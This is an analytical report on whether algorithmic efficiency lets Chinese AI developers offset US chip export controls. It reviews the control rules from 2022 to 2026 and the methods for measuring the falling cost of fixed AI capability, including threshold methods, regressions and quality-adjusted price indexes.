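# Measuring how far algorithmic efficiency offsets restrictions on advanced AI chips

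## Chip export controls, computing power and efficiency

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse applications. The aim is to limit the computing power with which Chinese companies develop and run the most capable AI models. Chinese developers have still released strong models, often at much lower prices than their American rivals charge. A common explanation is that they have found more efficient algorithms, which need less computation for the same performance. If that is right, the question is how much of the chip shortfall this efficiency makes up for.

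People debating chip export controls often conflate four claims: that AI is getting cheaper, that algorithms are getting more efficient, that Chinese developers trail by less time than before, and that the controls are failing. Each can be true without the others. A company can cut its price by accepting a thinner margin. A new algorithm can help an American developer as much as a Chinese one. A Chinese developer can narrow the gap by renting chips it cannot buy. Controls can also slow a developer considerably while prices fall, because the slowdown is relative to how fast it would have moved with all the chips it wanted, which nobody can observe.

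### Why AI developers need advanced chips

AI researchers measure computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They also use "compute" to mean the stock of chips that does this work. Training sets a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, by running very large amounts of text through the model. Inference uses the finished model to produce output.

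Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 2,000 of them would finish the run in about 87 days. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for China to comply with the American limits. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, puts the H100's computational performance at 6.7 times the H20's. The same run would therefore take about 19 months on 2,000 H20s. To finish in 87 days, the developer would need some 13,400 of them, and more electricity and networking to run them. Weaker chips make a training run slower and more expensive, but they don't prevent it.

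The chips in a large run must also constantly exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as how fast each chip calculates.

Inference places different demands on hardware than training does. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of that reading (memory bandwidth) often limits how fast it can generate text. The H20 is the standard example of a chip that is poor at training but good at inference, and RAND urged the US government in February 2025 to restrict it for that reason.

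The line between training and inference has also become less clear. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers train them by having them generate many such chains and rewarding the good ones, so much inference now happens during training. Developers also use compute for experiments, most of which they throw away. These experiments are how they find better algorithms, so a chip shortage can slow the efficiency gains that are supposed to offset it.

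### What the controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and administers the rules, brought advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items under control in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The chip provisions took effect on 21 October 2022, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The rule covered a chip only if it met two tests, one for arithmetic speed and one for data transfer, which the summary gives as 600 gigabytes a second or more into and out of the chip. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower data links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s.

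A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed that gap a year later. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) sets out the changes, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The bureau dropped the test on links, kept the one on arithmetic speed, and added a limit on performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. It also extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the rule introduced a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

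Nvidia's H20 chip stayed below the 2023 thresholds, but the US government changed its policy on the chip twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence, which stopped sales. In July it assured the company that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes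 a second. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer as a result and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so buyers covered by a licence could get roughly 6.7 times the H20's performance per chip.

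None of these rules directly addressed renting computing power. After the 2023 rule, many Chinese companies turned to data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes. The bureau warned about the practice in May 2025. Its guidance, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises, listed supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies as a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, but did not impose a general licence requirement.

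Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who knowingly exports or transfers covered chips for use in a data center needs a licence if the data center, wherever it is, provides more than 12 million TPP in aggregate to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The capacity of linked data centers is counted together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule in detail. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold with about 750 H100s or H200s. The training run in the example above would take more than seven months on that many H100s. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes, the rule also covers chips already in place if a data center later turns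 them over to such customers. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026). The bureau maintains that earlier rules already covered some of these arrangements, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable.

"Restricted" has meant different things at different times. A Chinese model from 2024 may have been trained on chips that its developer bought legally in 2023, and one from mid-2026 on chips in Malaysia. Any estimate of how far efficiency offset the restrictions has to start from the compute that the developer could use at the time.

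### Efficiency, effective compute, cost and price

A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance on the same hardware. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and uses the same amount the next year, with methods that need only a third of the compute for any given result. Its physical compute is unchanged, but its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has tripled to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in terms of the first year's methods. The new model performs as well as one trained with the old methods on three times as many chips.

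According to RAND, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every eight months over twelve years. That is 18 halvings, a total reduction of about 262,000x, or 2.8x a year. RAND adds that hardware performance for a given cost doubles every two years, or 1.4x a year. Together, these rates reduce the cost of a fixed result by about 4x a year. This roughly matches RAND's example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8x a year.

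A company under export controls cannot count on the full decline in cost, because part of it comes from better chips, which the controls restrict. Anyone who treats the whole decline as an efficiency gain is assuming that the company has hardware it may be unable to buy.

Prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency because they depend on a provider's profit margin as well as its cost of serving a request. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for its comparable model, o1. RAND reports this as a difference in cost but adds that DeepSeek's margins may have been thin. OpenAI's margins may also have been high, so the price ratio cannot show how much of the gap, if any, came from efficiency.

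The R1 figure is also about inference, while the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 is about training, yet commentators often cite the two as evidence of the same thing. Training efficiency and inference efficiency can even move in opposite directions. A developer that trains a small model for much longer than usual uses more compute on training in order to use less on each answer.

### Two forms of the offset claim

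"Efficiency offsets the controls" can be an absolute claim that a restricted developer can still reach a given capability, whatever its rivals are doing by then. It can also be a relative claim that the developer keeps pace with rivals who can buy all the chips they want.

The absolute claim can be true while the relative claim is false. Suppose a restricted developer has 1 unit of compute a year and an unrestricted rival has 10. Both use equally good algorithms, which become three times as efficient each year, and a certain capability requires 10 units of effective compute.

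| Year | Efficiency (year 0 = 1) | Restricted developer's effective compute | Unrestricted rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 270 |

The rival has the capability from the start. The restricted developer reaches it a little after the end of year 2 without any extra chips, so the absolute claim holds. But by then the rival's effective compute is about 100, still ten times the restricted developer's. If the rival were also doubling its stock of chips every year, the gap would have passed fortyfold, and the restricted developer would still have reached the capability at the same time.

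Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows the same pattern in test results. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government evaluators tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed American models, which the evaluators ran with safeguards off, did so six or seven times in ten. Moonshot still trailed, but its model had a capability previously limited to a few closed models. It is unclear how much of this is due to efficiency, because an analyst quoted by Lin says the company relies heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

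Whether the absolute or the relative claim matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If they are meant to keep a particular capability from China permanently, the absolute claim is damaging, because steady progress in algorithms will eventually defeat any fixed limit on chips. The January 2026 rule refers to maintaining American "technological superiority", which is a relative aim, so anyone arguing that the controls fail by that standard has to show that the gap is closing.

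RAND's main argument against the offset claim concerns its relative form, that efficiency gains narrow the gap between follower and leader. An efficiency gain lets a follower re-create an existing capability with less compute, but it also lets a leader with hundreds of thousands of chips go further with the compute it has, as long as the leader can use the gain too. American companies can adopt the many methods DeepSeek publishes but keep much of their own work secret, so the flow of ideas may well favour the side with more chips.

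Some critics go further and argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more inventive. RAND replies that if a lack of compute produced better ideas, startups with few chips would be leading the field. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the companies with the most chips also have the most money and staff, so we cannot isolate the effect of chips by comparing them with startups. RAND's other point, that scarcity also limits experiments, seems sounder. Nobody can infer the net effect of scarcity from the quality of one model.

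Measuring the offset requires four quantities, given here with their values from the example. The efficiency rate is how fast algorithms improve for everyone (3x a year). The difference in efficiency is how much better one developer's algorithms are than another's at the same date (none, in the table). The compute gap is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's (10x). The lag is the time the follower takes to match what the leader has already done (2.1 years). If the restricted developer's algorithms were twice as efficient as its rival's, the gap in effective compute would shrink from tenfold to fivefold, and the lag from 2.1 years to about 1.5. Measured in logarithms, the developer would have offset 30% of the compute gap.

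The efficiency rate is the number people quote most, but on its own it supports only the absolute claim. The relative claim depends on the difference in efficiency between developers, which is far harder to observe because companies publish their prices but seldom disclose how much compute a model took or which methods they used.

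## Tracking the cost of a fixed level of capability

The most direct way to see how fast AI is getting more efficient is to track the price of a given result over time, since providers publish their prices. Prices also depend on hardware, profit margins and competition, so analysts have to correct for these to find the efficiency rate. Even before those corrections, published estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than 2x to 900x a year, largely because analysts held different things fixed, covered different dates, and priced either tokens or finished tasks.

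### The threshold method

The analyst chooses a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers) and a target score, usually one that a well-known model achieved. For each later date, they look up the cheapest model on the market that scores at least as well, which gives a series of record-low prices. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of these prices over time, because a price that falls by the same percentage every year forms a straight line on a log scale. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year, where 10x means that the price ends the year at a tenth of where it started.

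Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, applied the method to six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One of their thresholds was the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 got 33% of the questions right. Six models in turn set the lowest price for that score or better:

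| Date | Cheapest model at or above GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 310 over 21 months, or about 27x a year based on the first and last prices alone. The line fitted to all six prices gives a fall of 40x a year.

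Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and threshold. The slowest falls were for the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and the fastest was for the level of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. They noted that the fastest falls had all happened in the most recent year and might not last. That caution was justified, because the 900x figure rests on four models over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60x. The 900x rate comes from extending the fitted line to a full year.

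METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the cost of a fixed level of capability as the smallest expenditure at which a system reaches the target score, which is finite only if the system can reach that score at all. The price series therefore begins with the first model to reach the score, and its first price is whatever that model's developer chose to charge while it had no competition. A rate of decline measured from that price may partly reflect the end of a temporary monopoly.

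### Price per token and cost per task

Cottier and colleagues tracked the price per token. This was a reasonable measure of cost while models wrote answers of similar length, but buyers also pay for a reasoning model's chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and writes 2,000 tokens to answer a question, so each answer costs 2 cents. Its successor costs $5 per million but reasons at length and writes 10,000 tokens, so each answer costs 5 cents. The token price has halved, but the cost per answer has risen 2.5x. The new model would save money only if it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens per answer.

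The comparison also depends on accuracy. If the old model answers half the questions correctly and the new one 90%, a correct answer costs 4 cents from the old model and about 5.6 cents from the new one. The new model then costs 1.4x as much per correct answer, although it costs 2.5x as much per answer. It may also solve problems that the old one could not solve at any price, which a comparison of averages does not show.

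The number of tokens used varies widely by task. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It’s more expensive than ever* (2025) gives 50 to 500 tokens for a simple chatbot answer and 100,000 to more than a million for a task in which the model works through many steps on its own. A company that moves from simple chatbot answers to these longer tasks will pay more even if token prices fall tenfold.

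A price cut can fail to lower the cost per task, even on the same set of tests. Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5.1's charge for storing a prompt for reuse by 75%. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that the model still cost $3.69 per task on a widely used collection of benchmarks, compared with $3.14 for its predecessor, and attributes the increase to longer answers and more reasoning. Cost per task can also fall without a change in token prices. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 needs on average 26% fewer compute steps for similar performance.

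The distinction matters for comparisons between Chinese and American models, which people usually make by token price. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30. But The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) estimates that on the same collection of benchmarks Kimi K3 writes about 48,000 tokens per task and Sol about 26,000, so a task costs $0.72 with Kimi K3 and $0.78 with Sol. Kimi K3 also scores slightly lower, so it may be no cheaper at equal performance. The exact figures are doubtful because the estimate leaves out input tokens and the author inferred some of the token counts. Some Chinese models are still much cheaper per task. DeepSeek's V4 Flash writes about three times as many tokens as Sol, but at $0.28 per million tokens a task costs about 2 cents, for a clearly lower score.

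### Estimating the fall from many models at once

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from old copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. They multiplied the lowest price that any provider offered for each model by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI tested it.

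They did this for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of practice papers for the AIME (an American mathematics competition for high-school students), and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in software. Each change in a model's price counts as a new data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 data points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19 models.

Instead of choosing one threshold, the researchers used all the scores together in a regression:

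log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost between models with the same score. A value of −1.67, for example, means that cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year, since e^1.67 is about 5.3. The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. Gundlach and colleagues chose the logit because earlier research found that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, with slow gains near the top.

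Their main estimates use only models on the cost frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. This leaves 53 data points on GPQA Diamond. The table gives the annual fall in cost with 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Cost frontier | Points | All models | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 53 | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) | 135 |
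| AIME practice papers | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 42 | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32.2) | 13 | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) | 21 |

A factor below 1 means that the price rose, so the results for SWE-bench Verified are compatible with no fall in price, or even with a rise of almost half each year. The evidence for a fall is much stronger on the other two benchmarks, though their intervals are probably too narrow because the regression treats every point as independent, even though a model whose price changed several times contributes several points with the same score.

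Costs fell more slowly when the researchers included all models. They attribute this to many developers aiming for something other than a low price for a given score, such as speed. The frontier estimate therefore describes the savings of a buyer who always switches to the lowest-priced model that achieves a given score.

The researchers also divided the GPQA Diamond scores into bands and tracked the cheapest models in each. Costs fell 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x in the lowest. The 5.3x estimate comes from a regression with a single time coefficient, so it averages over these differences and cannot show them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may have found more ways to make strong models cheaper, such as distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and designs that use only part of the model for each token. The trend line fitted badly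 in the 40% to 60% band because the price dropped suddenly, which they suspect was due to competition.

These rates are far below most of those from Epoch AI. The researchers give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that recent models use, their data begin later and so exclude the rapid early price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They also cite Erol and colleagues (2025), who measured the cost of a correct answer and found that it fell 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2x on another. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and including only models that anyone can download and host, the researchers found a remaining fall of about 3x a year, which they attribute to algorithms.

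### Epoch AI's estimate of 2026

Epoch AI has since published an estimate that also counts the tokens each model uses. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, find that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls 13x in a year, to about 8% of its starting level.

The study applies the threshold method to many scores on five benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026), a Portuguese news report, lists them as GPQA Diamond, the AIME practice papers, the first three levels of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems) and two sets of puzzles based on games, one of them chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that costs fell 7x to 10x a year on the games and 16x to 19x on the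 mathematics.

In the summary's example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, which the summary calls a 725-fold fall. The 75% is rescaled so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corresponds to 81.25% of answers correct. Roodman and Bye give o3's release date as 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 itself in April. If the $0.30 is o3's price, the fall took about 15 months.

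Either way, the cost in this example fell much faster than average, since 725x in 18 months is about 80x a year. One reason may be that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. On average across the five benchmarks, the cost falls 75x a year when a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7x a year two years later. Pplware reports that three of the five benchmarks show this slowdown. Roodman and Bye suggest that it occurs because a company can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers. The study did not test that explanation, and rapid technical improvement just after a breakthrough would produce the same pattern.

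Emberson and Roodman's estimate of 13x doesn't contradict the lower figures from Gundlach and colleagues, because the intervals are so wide. It lies well inside Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the AIME papers and slightly above the one for GPQA Diamond. Both teams counted tokens, so longer answers cannot explain the difference. The choice of benchmarks could, because both teams found that costs fell faster in mathematics than in at least one other field, so an average depends on how many mathematics benchmarks it includes. Emberson and Roodman also cover a longer period.

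The study acknowledges several limits. It has only three years of detailed data, which could reasonably be averaged in several ways, and its claim that the same rate goes back to 2021 relies on coarser evidence. Developers may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, in which case the cost of a score falls faster than the cost of the ability it is supposed to measure. Few customers switch to the cheapest model whenever a new one appears, so most see their costs fall by less than 13x a year.

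### How much the choices matter

The prices that Epoch AI published with its 2025 estimate make it possible to see what happens when one choice changes and the rest stay the same. These are the results for four thresholds on GPQA Diamond, with the annual falls calculated from the fitted lines:

| Threshold | First price | Last price | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (GPT-4) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 40x |
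| 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | $15.00, November 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 47x |
| 53% (GPT-4o) | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | 900x |
| 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $6.00, June 2024 | $0.18, February 2025 | 250x |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 53%, a difference of about six questions on a test of 198, increases the rate almost twentyfold. The first three series all end with Microsoft's small Phi-4 at the same price, but they start at different times. GPT-4o was already cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo and came out six months later, so a series starting with GPT-4o shows a slightly smaller price fall in about half the time. Without Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have set the next record-low prices at GPT-4o's level, and the rate would have been about 150x.

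The measured rate of price decline depends on the start date, even with the threshold held at GPT-4's level. Leaving out GPT-4's own launch price and starting in November 2023 raises the rate from 40x to about 75x. Starting in May 2024 shows almost no decline, because the lowest price fell only from $0.13 to $0.12 over the next seven months. Nearly all of the fall came in the spring of 2024, when three new models cut the lowest price from $15 to $0.13 in under three months.

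GPT-4's level is also a different standard on each benchmark. The cost of reaching it falls about 16x a year on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 36x on HumanEval (short programming tasks), 40x on GPQA Diamond and nearly 80x on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond is a particularly poor measure of its abilities, because the questions have four options and guessing alone would score 25%.

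A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. After that, analysts have no new thresholds to add, and the existing ones age. Since older levels get cheaper more slowly, the measured rate drops even if progress on harder tasks hasn't slowed. Analysts who keep adding difficult benchmarks will therefore find a higher rate than those who keep using the old ones. Saturation also makes regressions less reliable. A few ambiguous questions or luck could account for a rise from 95% to 97%, but on the logit scale that rise counts more than six times as much as one from 50% to 52%.

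For a buyer who pays per task and switches to the cheapest model that can do the work, a fair estimate is that the cost of a fixed level of capability fell by about 5x to 13x a year, averaged over roughly 2023 to 2026. This estimate rests mostly on mathematics and science questions. The rates in the hundreds describe short periods, so compounding them over several years would be a mistake.

### Why the best models cost more to run

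While fixed levels of performance got cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year. Both can happen because the record keeps rising. Suppose this year's record is 60%, at $1 per question, and next year the same score costs 10 cents. If the new record is 80%, and reaching it takes 100 times as much inference as reaching 60%, the record-holding model will cost $10 per question, ten times as much as this year's.

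Developers have made larger models and, above all, models that reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The direction is clear, but the estimate of 3x to 18x is rough because only seven models held the record on GPQA Diamond during the period, and only five on each of the other benchmarks.

Some of the apparent technical progress therefore comes from extra spending. To estimate how much, the researchers compared how fast scores on the cost frontier improved with and without controlling for cost. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year without the control and 0.68 with it, so higher spending accounts for roughly half of the improvement. On the AIME exams, the gain fell only from 2.6 to 2.2. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for successful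 answers, improved models' mathematics and programming without directly making them more expensive to run.

A higher cost per task doesn't necessarily make AI more expensive relative to human workers, because the tasks are also getting longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that among the tasks AI systems completed, the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise with the length of the task. It notes that this finding is subject to a strong selection effect, because the systems fail at most long tasks and probably succeed at those that happen to be cheap.

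For a company with few chips, these trends have opposite effects. Falling costs at a fixed level let it serve more users with an existing capability, which supports the absolute form of the offset claim. Rising costs at the frontier mean it needs more inference compute each year to match the newest models, both for training and for serving customers. Epoch AI argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that this burden may be short-lived, because any given capability soon becomes cheaper. If costs fall 13x a year, a task that costs $10 when a model first manages it costs about 77 cents a year later. A restricted developer with access to the same savings could then offer the capability widely, though by then the leading developers would have more capable models.

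## Price indexes that adjust for quality

The threshold method tracks only the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score. Economists usually track prices across a market with a price index, which summarises the whole price list. AI prices have fallen much more slowly by that measure. The most detailed index so far fell by about 1.7x a year, while Emberson and Roodman found a fall of 13x a year at fixed levels of performance. Both figures can be right because they measure different things over different periods.

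### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

An average of prices is a poor measure of what buyers get for their money when products keep improving. If models cost $10 on average both this year and next, but next year's are twice as good, the average stays the same even though each dollar buys more.

A matched-model index compares each model's price only with that same model's earlier price. The analyst takes every model on sale in two consecutive months, divides its later price by its earlier one and averages the ratios. Multiplying the monthly averages together gives the index. A new model has no earlier price, so it enters the calculation only in its second month. Zhu (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in its consumer price index.

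A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how much buyers pay for extra quality. It then removes the part of the price change due to quality, which leaves the price change at constant quality.

Suppose three models come out four months apart, each much better than the last and at nearly the same price. Their developers then cut prices by about 1% every four months.

| Month | Model A (capability 1) | Model B (capability 2) | Model C (capability 4) | Matched-model index | Newest model's price per unit of capability |
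|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | | | 100 | $10.00 |
| 4 | $9.90 | $9.80 | | 99 | $4.90 |
| 8 | $9.80 | $9.70 | $9.60 | 98 | $2.40 |

The matched-model index falls by 2% in eight months because it includes only the small price cuts on existing models. The price of a unit of capability falls by 76%. All of that fall comes when B and C enter the market, and the matched-model index excludes the price changes caused by new entries.

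The last column assumes that a model with twice the capability is worth twice as much. A hedonic index instead estimates the value of capability from price differences between models on sale in the same month. The three models in the example cost almost the same in month 8, so a regression on them alone would show no premium for capability, and the hedonic index would barely fall either. The estimate has to come from a wider price list that includes both small, cheap models and large, expensive ones. Outdated models that stay on the list at their old prices make the premium look smaller, which can slow the index's measured fall.

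Economists faced the same problem with microprocessors. Zhu notes that once manufacturers stopped cutting the posted prices of old chips, the matched-model index understated how fast computing power was getting cheaper.

### From benchmark scores to a price index

The November 2026 revision of Zhu's study covers text and programming models that companies sell to software developers. It combines 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Most of the prices come from archived web pages. About 500 models have both prices and scores. Each price blends the prices of input and output tokens in a ratio of three to one.

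No benchmark covers all of these models, so Zhu estimates a single capability number for each model from all its scores:

logit(score) = a × (capability − d) + error

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Zhu fixes a at 1 and d at 0 for GPQA Diamond, so a model with capability 0 should answer about half of its questions correctly and a model with capability 1 about 73%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and the same a, the model with capability 1 would score about 27%.

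Benchmarks saturate, so the scale needs some benchmarks that link early models to recent ones. Zhu uses ten of these "anchors". Every anchor has at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separates the recent models from one another. The study fits the anchors first and then holds their values fixed while it fits everything else, so a fault in the anchors affects the whole scale.

The index comes from a second regression:

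log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β is the premium for capability. The difference between two month effects is the price change at constant capability. Zhu runs the regression on 13 months of prices, keeps the change between the last two months, moves the window forward by a month and repeats. The index is the sum of these monthly changes.

The price premium for more capable models shrank considerably as the window moved forward in time. With the capability estimates taken at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost 3.5x as much in the first window and 1.9x as much in the last.

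### What the index shows for 2025 and 2026

Zhu reports price changes in natural logarithms. A drop of 0.51 a year in the log price means the price falls 40% a year, or by a factor of about 1.7.

That is the main result for January 2025 to July 2026. Its 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.89, or a fall of 10% to 59% a year. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07 a year, or 7%, so it missed 86% of the decline.

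The average price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Their average capability rose by almost one standard deviation a year, which was worth 0.58 a year at the estimated premium. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the quality-adjusted price fall of 0.51 a year.

The index fell in steps, and half of the fall happened in two months of 2025, with drops of 0.15 in February and 0.23 in September. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and OpenAI's small models GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. The next largest drop, 0.10 in May, followed the entry of two more small OpenAI models. Price changes on existing models moved the index by no more than 0.002 in any of these months. When Zhu removed one model at a time, DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the February drop, so a Chinese release clearly affected the market. But the May and September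 drops came mostly from OpenAI, an American company with ample access to chips.

From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. The lower end of the interval is a 17% fall in prices over seven months, so prices may still have been falling.

A rate based on so few steps depends heavily on the start and end dates. Starting in February 2025, after that month's drop, lowers it from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the figure in the first version of the paper. Zhu withdrew that figure because August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and 286 of July's 295 listings were missing from the August data. The median price change among the 203 models with prices in both months was zero. The revised paper discloses that Zhu decided to withdraw the figure after seeing the August result.

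The index also counts every listing equally, including models that hardly anyone uses. Zhu could weight by use for only 56 models on one marketplace in 2025. For these, a simpler hedonic index fell by a factor of about 7 a year with equal weights (1.94 in natural logs) and about 22 when weighted by tokens processed (3.07). This sample is too small to correct the main estimate, but it does show how much the choice of models matters, since even the equally weighted figure is almost four times the main one in logs.

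Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell. Three versions of the per-task index give a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The per-task data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they cannot be used to test the 13x estimate. The revised paper withdraws the first version's per-task result.

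### Suspect benchmarks and the spacing of the scale

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Zhu planned to test for contamination by comparing models released before a benchmark's publication with later ones of the same estimated capability. The earlier models cannot have trained on the benchmark, so if it behaves differently for the later ones, contamination may be the reason. This comparison wasn't possible because seven of the ten anchors were older than nearly every model in the data. A second test compared models by year of release. Six of the nine anchors it could cover behaved differently from year to year, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). This is a reason to suspect contamination, but doesn't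 prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two scales, but the rate of decline fell.

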